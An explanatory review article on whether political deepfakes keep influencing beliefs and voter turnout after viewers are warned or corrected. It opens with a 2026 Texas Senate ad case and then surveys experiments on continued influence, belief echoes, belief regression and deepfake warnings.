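# Does Synthetic Political Media Still Shift Beliefs and Depress Voter Turnout After It Is Detected?

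## What are the two claims about detected political fakes?

Synthetic political media is video, audio or images about politics made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). It includes deepfakes, AI-made video or audio that appears to show a person saying or doing something they did not. In September 2026 Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas and Republican candidate for the US Senate, released a deepfake of his Democratic opponent, state representative James Talarico. His campaign timed the ad for a Republican convention in Dallas, according to the San Antonio Current. The ad was one of well over 100 AI ads in that year's midterm elections. It is a useful case because a viewer could know the footage was synthetic and still learn something true from it.

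The ad, "King James", opens with the digital Talarico saying, "In the beginning, God was nonbinary." He then says that God created six genders, describes Jesus as a "radical feminist" and calls himself "a Christian who hates Christianity". A narrator says Talarico is wrong for Texas and America, and Paxton appears on screen to approve the message. This account comes from *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026), an article in the LGBTQ+ magazine The Advocate that is openly hostile to the ad. *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026), a Washington Post story, adds that the fake Talarico defaces a Bible with a crayon drawing of himself. A disclaimer appears briefly in small text at the bottom of the screen: "Certain video content depicted in this advertising was generated by artificial intelligence."

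Talarico never gave this speech, but much of it draws on things he did say. He has said that God is nonbinary, and later explained that he meant God transcends gender. The "six genders" remark goes back to a 2021 legislative debate in which, according to The Advocate, he discussed chromosomal variations and the biological complexity of sex. The remark about hating Christianity comes from a podcast interview that The Washington Times (2026) dates to March 2021. Paxton's campaign left out Talarico's explanation that he kept returning to the faith because he found the teachings of Jesus more radical than any political or economic philosophy. The script mixes real remarks, some without their context, with altered wording in one continuous performance.

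A viewer who read the disclaimer would know that the footage was artificial, but not whether Talarico had said the words. Blaze Media's *Ken Paxton finally hits back* (2026), from a conservative outlet that liked the ad, describes it as AI-generated and the speech as a fictional monologue, yet uses the phrase "James Talarico's own words" in its headline. Someone who believed the headline would think Talarico had said all of it, when he had said only some of it. The ad might also affect how viewers feel about him. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, that people who see a public figure doing something bad "might still have negative emotions about them as a result", even when they recognise the ad as synthetic. This is an expert's expectation about viewers in general, and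 nobody had measured the effect for this ad. Viewers could also direct their negative feelings at the sponsor. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that Paxton risked a share of the public backlash against AI and would probably have done better to present the quotations on their own.

### Residual influence and demobilisation

People who worry about ads like this one often treat two claims as one. The first is that a detected fake, one the viewer has recognised or been told is not genuine, still changes what people believe or how they feel about the person shown. Its *residual influence* is the effect that remains after a warning, label or correction, compared with people who never saw the fake. The second claim is that exposure to such material makes people less likely to vote at all. *Demobilisation* is a fall in turnout caused by campaign messages or other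 political communication.

Testing these claims requires distinguishing four outcomes. Belief, the narrowest, is whether the viewer thinks Talarico said that God created six genders. Attitude is how warmly the viewer regards him, and it can change even if belief does not. Political scientists use the term "belief echo" for an attitude that stays changed after the person has stopped believing the false claim behind it. Vote choice is whom the viewer votes for, and it is harder to change than attitude, since a committed Democrat can think a little less of Talarico and still vote for him. Turnout is whether the viewer votes at all.

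Suppose everyone who saw "King James" knew it was synthetic but still thought worse of Talarico. Residual influence would then be real, but turnout could rise or fall. A Republican who had planned to skip the election might vote to stop him. A lukewarm Democrat might stay home, while a keener one might vote out of anger at Paxton for running the ad. The net effect on turnout would depend on how many people responded in each way.

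Demobilisation can likewise occur without residual influence. A steady supply of fakes might make the whole campaign seem not worth the trouble, even to a viewer whose opinion of Talarico has not changed. Kreps told Walker that constant vigilance about what is real can become "tiring", but she was talking about how people treat content and made no prediction about voting. Campaigns mostly hope to get their own supporters to the polls. In a September NPR report, *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, Brumfiel (2026) judged it unclear whether AI ads would bring voters out, so even the direction of the effect on turnout remains open.

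Changes in vote choice and turnout also affect an election differently. If 1,000 people intend to vote and ten of them switch from Talarico to Paxton, the gap between the candidates moves by 20 votes and turnout stays the same. If those ten Talarico supporters stay at home instead, the gap moves by ten votes and turnout falls by ten. If five supporters of each candidate stay at home, turnout falls by ten but the gap does not move. A fake could therefore change the result or demobilise voters without doing both.

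### How a viewer comes to know

Viewers can find out that a fake is fake in four ways, which differ in timing and in what they tell the viewer.

A viewer may simply suspect that a video is fake because the lips move oddly or the speech sounds unlike the politician. This suspicion is hard to study because the people who spot a fake of Talarico may know more about politics than the people who miss it, or may like him and want the video to be false. If they think better of him afterwards than the others do, they may well have done so before they saw the video.

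Viewers see a warning before the video. A specific warning identifies one item as fake, while a generic warning states only that fakes exist.

An AI label appears during viewing and indicates how an item was made, which need not mean that the content is untrue. Paxton's line of small print was an AI label, and so was the faint "AI generated" watermark that Shuham describes on an earlier ad from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races. In that ad, an AI-generated Talarico reads out posts from the social network X. PolitiFact (2026) found that the posts are real but the footage is fake, and Shuham notes that the fake Talarico adds invented commentary such as "this one is touching". A viewer who took the watermark to mean that the posts were false would have been wrong.

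A correction comes afterwards. Gore (2026), in *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity*, fact-checked "King James" on 15 September, at least six days after the ad came out. He objected to the missing context but accepted that the real Talarico had made several of the statements. Viewers could learn from the fact-check which impressions to revise, information missing from the disclaimer, but only if they came across the article and still remembered the ad when they read it.

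The makers of much synthetic political media are not trying to fool anyone, so the question of detection hardly arises. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) sorted 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election by whether they looked realistic and whether they portrayed their subject positively or negatively. Only 11.6% were realistic and negative, the type most people have in mind when they think of deepfakes. Another 10.1% were realistic and positive, such as a politician giving a good speech that never took place. The remaining 78.3% were obviously fictional, with 43.5% of the sample celebrating a politician, for instance as a superhero, and 34.8% mocking one.

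These figures count items, so they don't show how many people saw each type, and realism is only a rough guide to the maker's intent. Some videos from the Texas campaign are hard to classify. "King James" puts a lifelike face and voice into a scene that few people would take for news footage. Dan Patrick, the state's lieutenant governor, posted clips in which his opponent, Vikki Goodwin, appears at a college football game and proposes a brisket tax and a happiness tax. His spokesman called such videos parodies, but Goodwin reported them to the police under a Texas law against deceptive deepfakes.

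Wack and colleagues argue that unrealistic deepfakes may work through humour, emotion and association, without deceiving anyone. They cite a series of images that used P'Nut, a squirrel famous on Instagram that officials had put down, to rally support for Donald Trump. Such images can make a voter like Trump more without convincing them that the squirrel endorsed him. The argument is plausible, but the study measured how common each type of deepfake was, not how any type affected viewers. If they are right, telling people that such an image is fake would do very little, because they already know.

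### How researchers measure an effect

Comparing Texans who saw "King James" with Texans who did not would show little about the ad's effect. Campaigns choose their audiences, and people choose what they watch, so the two groups would have differed before anyone saw the ad. Experimenters avoid this problem with *random assignment*, in which chance alone decides who sees what. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in party, age, interest in politics and everything else, so a later difference between them is due to the video, apart from some chance variation.

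To measure residual influence, an experiment needs at least three groups: one watches the fake with no warning, one watches it with a warning, and a *control condition* never sees it. Suppose people rate the politician from 0 to 100, and the averages (invented here for illustration) are 40 for the unwarned group, 46 for the warned group and 50 for the control group. Without a warning, the fake lowered his rating by ten points. The warning reduced that drop to four points, which is the residual influence. If the experimenter had left out the control group, the results would show only that warned viewers rated the politician six points higher than unwarned ones. That would be good evidence that warnings help, but it wouldn't show how much of the fake's effect remains.

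Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results to a *standardised effect size*. The most common is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

If the standard deviation in the example is 20 points, the residual influence of four points is a d of 0.2. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 58% of the control group rate the politician above the warned group's average. That figure would be 50% if the fake had no remaining effect.

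For turnout, researchers usually report *percentage points*, the difference between two percentages. A fall from 50% to 49% is one percentage point, though it means 2% fewer voters. A change that size can matter in a close race, but it is very hard to detect because it corresponds to a d of only 0.02. To have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.2 by the usual statistical standard, an experimenter needs roughly 390 people in each group. Detecting a one-point fall in turnout from 50% takes about 39,000 in each group. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about attitudes from an online experiment with 2,000 participants, but if they find no change in turnout, they have ruled out only large changes.

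Most experiments on deepfakes do not observe voting. They ask people whether they intend to vote, often minutes after the video and sometimes with no election near. Many people say yes because voting is seen as respectable. Some who mean it will be ill or busy on election day, or will have forgotten the video by then. Asking after the election is not much more reliable, because some people who did not vote say they did. *Recorded turnout* avoids these problems. American election officials keep records of which registered voters cast a ballot, and researchers can match those records to the people or households in an experiment. Because the ballot is secret, the records show that a person voted but not for whom, so evidence on vote choice has to come from what people tell researchers or from district totals.

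## Why does information keep influencing people after it is corrected?

Psychologists were measuring residual influence long before deepfakes existed, mostly with invented news about accidents. In the best-known experiment, published in 1994 by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert of the University of Michigan, participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. They were told early on that the fire began with volatile chemicals stored in a closet, and later that the closet was empty. They then answered questions, including some that the messages hadn't addressed, such as why the fire spread so quickly, and many of them mentioned the chemicals.

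The *continued influence effect* is people's reliance on corrected information in later reasoning. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* reports that in the standard task, which uses 10 to 15 messages, people can keep using a discredited cause even when they show that they remember it was wrong.

It is unclear how well findings from the warehouse fire experiments apply to politics. Wittenberg and Berinsky (2020), in *Misinformation and Its Correction*, point out that the claim and the correction often come from the same source in these experiments, whereas a different source usually corrects a politician's false claim. The timing is also artificial, and most of the stories have nothing to do with participants' parties or prior opinions.

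### Competing explanations

One explanation is that people build a mental model of an event as they read about it. In the warehouse story, the chemicals are the cause of the fire, so removing them leaves a gap in the model. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, describe such gaps as uncomfortable, so people may prefer a complete but wrong account to a correct but incomplete one. If that is right, telling people only that the closet was empty is a poor correction, and adding that an arsonist lit the fire makes it much better.

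Experiments largely support this. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) report in *The continued influence effect and situation models* that giving people an alternative cause weakens the effect, though often without eliminating it. They also report that a false claim has more influence when it is central to the causal story. Johnson and Seifert had tested that prediction in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* by comparing information that supplied a cause with information that the story merely mentioned.

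If the gap explanation is right, political fakes should be easy to correct. When a claim that a senator took a bribe is corrected, nothing is left to explain, because there was no bribe. A deepfake of the bribe should be even easier to correct, because "his opponent's campaign generated it" fully explains the footage. If people still think less of the senator after the correction, something other than a gap is probably responsible.

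People may keep relying on corrected information because they fail to recall the correction. Suppose someone remembers both the report of chemicals in the closet and the correction that the closet was empty, but the chemicals come to mind automatically while recalling the correction takes effort. If they answer quickly, they may retrieve only the chemicals. The effect should then grow as the correction fades from memory, and it should vanish in people who have the correction in mind when they answer. If this explanation is right, a good correction would be memorable and repeated.

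Emotion may also explain why corrected information keeps influencing people. Wittenberg and Berinsky describe one version of this idea, in which a negative claim provokes stronger feelings than its correction. A voter who hears that a candidate took a bribe immediately thinks less of him. The correction provokes less feeling, so it only partly restores the voter's opinion. The voter could remember and believe the correction but still like the candidate less. More facts would do little to help, though thinking deliberately about the correction might. The surest remedy would be never to have heard the claim.

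Hey and colleagues tested the mental-model explanation directly, with 435 participants and a news report about a waterworks that shut down after dead fish were found in the water. Participants read that a company had dumped toxic chemicals, and later that there was no evidence against it. Each statement came from either a high-credibility journalist or a low-credibility blogger. Some participants learned the source's credibility just before reading the statement, and others only afterwards. Both groups knew it by the time they answered the final questions, so if recall were the problem, credibility should have affected both. It affected only those who had known in advance. Among them, a credible accusation had more lasting influence, and a credible retraction reduced that influence.

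The result is strong evidence that recall alone does not explain why corrected information keeps influencing people. It also suggests that a trusted source makes a correction more effective only if people know who the source is when they read it. But the mental model, as Hey and colleagues measured it, accounted for only part of the retraction's effect. Their story was also about the cause of an event, where gaps in a mental model matter most, so the study does not show whether the same holds for impressions of a person.

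People may also keep using corrected information because they do not believe the correction. *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, by Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, describes an experiment by O'Rear and Radvansky in which participants read about a minibus accident. They read that the passengers were elderly, and later that they were not. Of those who remembered the correction, over 40% did not believe it, and these participants used the false detail about as often as people who had received no correction. Someone who rejects a correction has not detected the falsehood, so experimenters have to measure belief as well as attitude to show that a detected falsehood still does harm.

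### Belief echoes

In *Belief Echoes*, Emily Thorson (2016), a political scientist at Syracuse University, reports three experiments in which negative political information kept shaping attitudes after a correction had discredited it. Her material included a false allegation that a fictional candidate had accepted donations from a convicted felon. *Maladies in the Misinformation Marketplace* (Thorson and Stohler, 2018) describes one of the experiments, which randomly assigned participants to read an article containing a false claim and its correction, the same article without the correction, or neither the claim nor the correction. The correction eliminated belief in the claim, but people who read the correction still rated the candidate lower than people who had never seen the claim.

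Speed did not solve the problem, since the echoes appeared even when the correction followed at once. Fact-checkers can hardly do better than that.

Thorson proposes two routes to a belief echo. The automatic route is the emotional process already described, in which the accusation makes a stronger impression than the correction, largely without people's awareness. The deliberative route is conscious reasoning, as when a voter accepts that the candidate did not take the felon's money but concludes that someone who attracts such stories has probably done something else wrong. This inference is sometimes reasonable, because a journalist's honest mistake may well start from something suspicious. It makes much less sense when the voter knows that a rival invented the story. A correction that explains who made a fake, and why, might therefore weaken the deliberative route without affecting the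 automatic one.

Accounts differ on how much party matters to the two routes. Thorson's doctoral dissertation, also titled *Belief Echoes* (2014), describes automatic echoes as occurring across party lines and deliberative ones as arising more often when the false claim fits a person's existing politics. Mickelberg and colleagues describe the 2016 results as an effect that appeared only when the candidate belonged to the party the participant opposed. On either account, a false claim is more likely to leave an echo among the opposing party's voters, most of whom would not have supported the candidate anyway. Such an echo could lower the candidate's average rating without losing them many votes.

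In two further experiments from the dissertation, Thorson found that politicians who make false claims suffer for it, so someone who tries to create belief echoes takes a risk.

Larger experiments have since found the same pattern with candidates who had no party. In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) invented 27 candidates for the Senate, the House or a governorship, each loosely based on a real politician who had been falsely accused. The accusations ranged from bribery and electoral fraud to sexual harassment and bestiality. Participants read a short biography of each candidate and then two mock social media posts. A third of the candidates had an accusation and a refutation, a third had an accusation and a neutral post, and a third had two neutral posts. The refutations appeared to come from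 a reputable news organisation's verified account and explained how the false story had arisen.

Cohen and colleagues analysed data from 437 people in their first experiment and 517 in the second, a preregistered replication. In both, participants gave lower ratings to candidates who had been accused and then cleared than to candidates who had never been accused. Immediately after the posts, the difference was d = 0.56 in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second, and 20 to 30 minutes later it was 0.27 in both. It was still 0.27 after two days in the second experiment. When participants chose between two candidates, they picked the cleared one less often than the one who was never accused (d = 0.26 and 0.23 after the short delay, and 0.22 after two days). Every participant rated all three kinds of candidate, so these figures express the average difference relative to how much it varied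 between participants, and they are not directly comparable with a d from two separate groups.

The refutations still prevented most of the drop in candidates' ratings. Without a refutation, an accusation lowered ratings from their level before any posts by d = 1.29 in the first experiment and 1.34 in the second. With a refutation, the drops were 0.39 and 0.36.

A gap in the story is unlikely to have kept the ratings down, because the refutations supplied an explanation. To check whether forgetting was responsible, Cohen and colleagues gave participants a memory test and then looked only at candidates for whom a participant had correctly identified which posts had appeared and which had not. Ratings were still lower after two days (d = 0.34). The same check on the choice task gave no clear result in the second experiment, but only 49 people had enough usable answers. After two days, people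 remembered accusations better than the matching neutral posts (d = 0.37), while refutations had no such advantage. Cohen and colleagues suspect that emotion strengthens both the memory of an accusation and its influence on judgement. This is plausible, but the memory test established only that people remembered the refutation, and some of them may not have believed it. Thorson's result, though smaller, is more informative about whether accusations still influence people who believe the correction.

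Refuted accusations influenced some people more than others, though the differences were modest. The influence was larger among people who said they trusted their intuition about what is true (correlations of 0.28 and 0.14 in the two experiments), and smaller among older people and those who knew more about how digital media work. Republicans were worse than Democrats at telling true headlines from false ones, but a refuted accusation influenced both equally. This suggests that recognizing falsehoods and disregarding them are partly separate skills.

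### Impressions that recover

Other researchers have found that a correction can completely restore a person's reputation. In a study by Ecker and Rodricks, participants read about a fictitious university student, including a report that he had slapped his girlfriend during an argument. After reading a retraction, they thought no worse of him than participants who had never read about the slap. Mickelberg and colleagues later found the same result in four experiments, but their participants rated the person repeatedly as they read, which may have drawn their attention to the latest item, the retraction.

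In their 2025 paper, Mickelberg and colleagues removed that difficulty by asking for ratings only at the end. Participants in three experiments, with about 100 people in each group, read 27 statements about a man named John. Most were dull, but in one he had an affair with his best friend's wife, kicked his dog in the head, or cut down his neighbours' beloved chestnut tree while they were out. Some participants later read a retraction of that statement. The researchers found a continued influence effect on John's likability for the dog statement, but no statistically detectable one for the affair or the tree.

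The results are less clear than a count of two successful corrections and one failure suggests. The retraction left about a fifth of the damage to John's reputation from both the dog story and the affair. Kicking the dog had hurt his reputation twice as much as the affair, so the remaining fifth was large enough to distinguish from chance. Only the tree-cutting left no damage. Mickelberg and colleagues pooled the three experiments and estimated an effect of −0.13 on a standardised scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.09. That range includes both zero and an effect larger than the one they found for the dog. With 100 people in a group, an experimenter has a good chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.4 but will miss many smaller ones.

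Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that the true effect on impressions may be very small and may depend on who the person is. John was an ordinary person, whereas people already expect a politician from the other party to be crooked, which helps the false claim persist. Cohen's candidates had no party, but they were politicians facing typical political charges, which many people will find easy to believe. This difference would reconcile most of the findings, though no single experiment has yet compared an ordinary person with a politician. For now, the best reading of the evidence on fictional people seems to be that corrected accusations still have a small influence on attitudes, which is larger when the accusation is more shocking.

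### The backfire effect

For several years many journalists and some researchers feared that correcting a false claim would make people believe it more strongly, which is called the *backfire effect*. This would be worse than continued influence, in which a correction works but only partly.

The fear that corrections can backfire goes back to five experiments that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran in 2005 and 2006 with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. Students read mock news articles in which a political figure made a dubious claim, for example about the war in Iraq. Some versions of the article debunked the claim. In two of the five experiments, the debunking increased belief among students whose politics inclined them to accept the claim. Nyhan and Reifler proposed that people silently argue against an unwelcome correction and, in doing so, become more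 convinced of their original view.

The backfire finding has not held up as a general rule. Wittenberg and Berinsky report that Wood and Porter found little sign of backfire across a wide range of divisive issues, even when they reused Nyhan and Reifler's wording. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan revises his own assessment, calling such effects extremely rare in practice and concluding that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, including among people who would rather not hear them. An election campaign therefore has little reason to withhold a correction for fear of strengthening a false belief. The correction may well not change opinions, though, because people often accept the fact but interpret it to suit their side, for instance by shifting the blame for it onto someone else.

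Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, do not settle how well the average correction works. Those that Nyhan reviews show moderate benefits for factual belief and smaller ones for real-world politics, though both may be inflated because successful experiments are easier to publish. In a more recent dispute about science misinformation, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend their finding that attempts to debunk false claims relevant to science do not succeed on average. Their *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* responds to critics who reject that conclusion. The meta-analysis behind it combined several kinds of study, including work on debunking and on continued influence. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, objects to such averages in principle, partly because they almost always include badly designed studies.

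An average can also mislead if it mixes comparisons with people who encountered the false claim but no correction and comparisons with people who never encountered the claim. Cohen's refutations left accused candidates better off than candidates whose accusations went uncorrected, but worse off than candidates nobody had accused.

### Belief regression

A correction may work at first and then fade as people return towards their earlier beliefs, which is called *belief regression*. Swire-Thompson and colleagues followed 612 Americans for a month to find out why this happens. Participants rated 32 statements from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). Half were facts and half were common false claims, such as that mercury in vaccines can cause harm. About two-thirds of the participants then read a short explanation of why each statement was true or false, with a reputable source. They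 rated every statement again immediately and a month later, and said whether they remembered the researchers calling it true or false.

The researchers measured regression with a simple index:

b = (d − i) / (p − i)

Here p is a person's belief before the correction, i the belief immediately after it and d the belief after the delay. Someone who starts at 8, drops to 2 and drifts back to 4 has an index of (4 − 2) / (8 − 2), or one third, which means they have lost a third of the correction's benefit. An index of 1 means they have lost all of it. Most people (78%) fell between 0 and 1, so they had slipped back but still believed the false claims less than at the start. About 10% ended up believing them more than at the start.

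Right after the corrections, participants believed 12% of the false claims. A month later they believed 27%.

Forgetting accounts for most of this rise. Cases in which people believed a claim and wrongly remembered that the researchers had called it true rose from 4% of answers immediately to 16% after a month. Cases in which people remembered that a claim was false but believed it anyway stayed roughly level, at 7% and 6%, though they should have increased if people had gradually stopped trusting the corrections. Differences in memory explained about two-thirds of the variation in regression between people, after an adjustment for imprecise measurement. Swire-Thompson and colleagues conclude that fact-checkers should repeat corrections and make them easier to remember. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky found in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* that a detailed explanation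 also kept beliefs accurate for longer, and that people over 65 were worse at retaining a correction.

Outside the laboratory, corrections can lose their effect faster or more completely, since few people read them as carefully as paid participants who have to rate each one for surprise. Wittenberg and Berinsky cite an experiment on the false rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels". After a week, people who had read a correction were no more likely to reject the rumour than the control group. According to Nyhan, belief that Obama was born in the United States rose after he released his full birth certificate in April 2011, but was back to its earlier level by 2012. Forgetting was probably not the only cause of that decline, because political figures kept repeating the false story.

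Belief regression makes belief echoes harder to identify. If voters think less of a candidate a month after a correction, some may know the accusation is false but still hold the attitude it created, while others may believe the accusation again. Reminding voters that it was false would help the second group but do little for the first. Researchers can tell the groups apart only with an experiment that measures belief and attitude together at each point in time.

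Experiments during a real campaign also found that beliefs and attitudes responded differently, but the results were more reassuring. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022), a team that included Thorson, ran eight experiments in the last two months of the 2020 US election and questioned the same people more than once. False claims made people's factual beliefs less accurate and fact-checks made them more accurate, an improvement that faded but did not disappear. The effects on attitudes were minuscule. Voters in a presidential race have usually made up their minds about the candidates, whereas Cohen's participants knew only a short biography and two posts. A false accusation can change opinions of a stranger far more, so the figures from fictional candidates probably apply better to a little-known challenger than to a president.

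## Do viewers rely on a deepfake after being warned that it is fake?

In the experiments by Thorson and by Cohen's team, people read the accusation first and the correction afterwards. A platform that spots a deepfake can do better by warning viewers before they watch. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) write in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* that most earlier experiments on deepfake warnings used a satirical clip already in circulation, and that none had the control condition needed to measure how much a deepfake still influences viewers despite a warning.

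Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, psychologists at the University of Bristol, made their own videos and ran three preregistered experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants.

### The bribe video

The first two experiments were about John Carter, a fictional local government official. Participants read a short introduction to him and then watched a one-minute video in which he admits to taking a bribe. It looked as if someone had secretly filmed him in a bar. In the transcript, which appears in an earlier version of the paper by Clark and Lewandowsky, *Seeing is Believing*, Carter falls silent while someone walks past with a beer, then says the police will never find the cash because it is in a safety deposit box in Jersey. To make the deepfake, the researchers filmed an actor and swapped his face for another actor's. For the control condition, they used the original recording and covered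 the incriminating words with slot machine noise.

In the first experiment, 75 Americans saw the deepfake after a specific warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", and 100 saw the control video with no warning. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The midpoint was labeled "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone with no evidence.

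The warned viewers averaged 0.87 and the control group −0.40, a large difference (d = 0.96). When participants explained their answers in their own words, 53% of the warned viewers thought Carter was guilty and cited the video's content, compared with 12% of the control group. Only 13% gave the warning as their sole reason for calling him not guilty or saying it was impossible to tell. The warned viewers also thought him less suitable for a public position (d = 1.02), so the flagged video affected their attitude to him as well as their belief about the bribe.

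The first experiment could not show how much the warning had helped, because everyone who saw the deepfake had been warned. The second experiment therefore used seven groups. Three saw the deepfake and three saw the genuine recording. For each video, one group received no warning, one received a generic warning that deepfakes exist, and one received the specific warning. The seventh group saw the control video.

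| Video and warning | People | Guilt rating | "Is it a deepfake?" rating | Thought him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 48 | −0.29 | 0.00 | 10% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 37 | 2.14 | 0.27 | 86% |
| Deepfake, generic warning | 40 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 62% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 34 | 0.62 | 1.88 | 47% |
| Real, no warning | 39 | 2.18 | 0.33 | 90% |
| Real, generic warning | 39 | 1.49 | −0.18 | 82% |
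| Real, specific warning | 38 | 1.29 | 0.97 | 66% |

These ratings give the residual influence directly. Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating from −0.29 to 2.14, or 2.43 points. With the specific warning the rating was 0.62, which is still 0.91 points above the control group:

residual share = (0.62 − (−0.29)) / (2.14 − (−0.29)) = 0.91 / 2.43 ≈ 37%

The warning therefore removed nearly two-thirds of the deepfake's effect on judgements of guilt and left a little over a third.

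With only 34 people in the warned group, that estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.91-point difference runs from about 0.2 to 1.6 points, or 9% to 66% of the unwarned effect, without accounting for uncertainty in the unwarned effect itself. The share of the effect that remained also depends on the measure, and is closer to half (37 of 76 percentage points) if one counts the people who thought Carter guilty because of the video instead of averaging ratings. The experiment is good evidence that some influence survived the warning, but it doesn't show that the 37% figure applies to other videos.

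The generic warning lowered the guilt rating almost as much as the specific warning did, but it had no detectable effect on whether people thought the video was a deepfake. It also lowered guilt ratings for the genuine recording, from 2.18 to 1.49. Viewers seem to have become warier of video evidence in general, which is a drawback when the evidence is real.

People who saw the genuine video with a false specific warning were also fairly inclined to believe the warning (0.97), though less so than people who saw the actual deepfake (1.88). Viewers probably considered both the warning and what they saw in the video. Their explanations also suggest this. Of the 28 people who saw the flagged deepfake and agreed that it was fake, 20 mentioned something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, and only 12 mentioned the warning.

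### The vegan influencer

Clark and Lewandowsky changed almost all the material for their third experiment. In a two-minute video, Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, apologises to her followers because somebody saw her eating a burger. This time the researchers generated the whole deepfake with AI, using a three-minute recording of the actor telling an unrelated story. The 223 British participants rated whether they believed that Palmer "was seen eating a burger".

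People who saw the deepfake after a specific warning averaged 1.04, compared with 2.00 for those who saw the genuine video without a warning (d = 0.53). Of the warned group, 56% believed the accusation because of the video, compared with 88% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning. The warning helped, but many people still relied on the video, in a setting that involved neither politics nor crime.

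The third experiment, however, can't yield a residual share because it had no control group. Clark and Lewandowsky instead compared the warned viewers with the midpoint of the scale, reasoning that people without evidence should answer "impossible to say". In the first two experiments, people without evidence answered slightly below the midpoint. Ratings of Palmer without evidence could fall on either side of it. Some people may already suspect that influencers don't live as they claim to, and would have given a rating above zero before seeing anything.

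### Viewers who said they knew

Some of the warned viewers did not accept the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky repeated their analyses with only the people who said the video was fake.

In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said the video was fake. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group (d = 0.97), and 54% of them still thought Carter was guilty because of what he said in the video. In the second experiment, the equivalent group had 47 members and averaged 0.43, compared with −0.29 in the control group (d = 0.44, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.85). That group also included people who had received only the generic warning and must have decided for themselves that the video was fake. In the third experiment, 30 of the 50 warned viewers said the video was fake. They averaged 0.67, and half of them believed the accusation because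 of the video.

These results are the least secure in the paper, though they are the most quotable. Random assignment does not make the *believers* in the warned group comparable with the control group, because people sorted themselves into that category after seeing the video. Political scientists call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable, and *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (2019) lists it among practices that many applied researchers use without realising the harm. *A note on dropping experimental subjects who fail a manipulation check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) shows that dropping these participants can cause serious bias, and argues for analysing everybody.

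The bias could go either way. People who think most officials are crooked may have been more likely to believe the confession was real. If so, excluding them leaves a more lenient group and makes the residual influence look too small. But some people tend to answer yes to any survey question. They would say both that the video is a deepfake and that Carter is guilty, so keeping them makes the influence look too large.

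In the first experiment, believing the warning that the video was fake apparently made no difference to how guilty Carter seemed, which hints at a problem. The 52 people who believed the warning averaged 0.87, and so did the whole warned group of 75, so the other 23 must also have averaged about 0.87. Believing the warning did make a difference in the third experiment, where those who believed it averaged 0.67, which puts the other 20 people at about 1.6.

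Disbelief in the warning alone probably does not explain the whole effect, judging by a rough calculation from the second experiment. Six of the 34 people who saw the flagged deepfake did not agree that it was fake. Even if all six had given the highest possible guilt rating, the other 28 would have averaged about 0.1, still above the control group's −0.29. However, a gap that small could easily be due to chance in a group of 28.

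Clark and Lewandowsky's phrase "knew the video to be fake" is also rather strong. They combined the answers "maybe", "probably" and "definitely", so the people they describe this way include some who thought only that the video might be a deepfake.

The researchers also excluded anyone who failed an attention check, which may matter more. To pass, people who watched the confession had to recall where Carter said the money was hidden, which he reveals in the last few seconds. Viewers who resisted the video by ignoring the rest of it once they knew it was fake would probably have failed the check and been excluded. The group that saw the flagged deepfake was the smallest in all three experiments. Chance could have produced that, but it is also what we would expect if the check removed the most resistant viewers.

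### A deepfake witness

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem of small groups in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, published in August. They ran two experiments, each with 1,250 British participants and about 250 per condition. Clark and Lewandowsky were among the co-authors, so the study is not an independent replication, but it used new material.

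Participants read a 400-word briefing on a fictional hit-and-run crash. It included statements from someone who arrived just after the crash, the victim's family, and Christian Whittaker, a local politician who complained about the dangerous road and promised that the culprit would be caught. The control group received only this briefing. The other groups then saw a deepfake of a woman on a community podcast who says she saw the driver's face and that it was Whittaker, who never appears in the deepfake himself.

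Half of those viewers first saw a warning, on screen for at least five seconds, that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was therefore likely to be false. In both experiments, the warning made viewers think Whittaker was less guilty, but they still thought he was considerably guiltier than the control group did.

By a rough estimate from the published test statistics and group sizes, about 60% of the deepfake's effect remained after the warning in the first experiment, and about two-thirds remained in the second when the video presented the witness as trustworthy. Both figures are higher than the 37% for the bribe video, though 60% is within the wide range of uncertainty around that estimate. The warning's wording may be one reason, since "likely to be false" leaves more room for doubt than a flat statement that a video is a deepfake.

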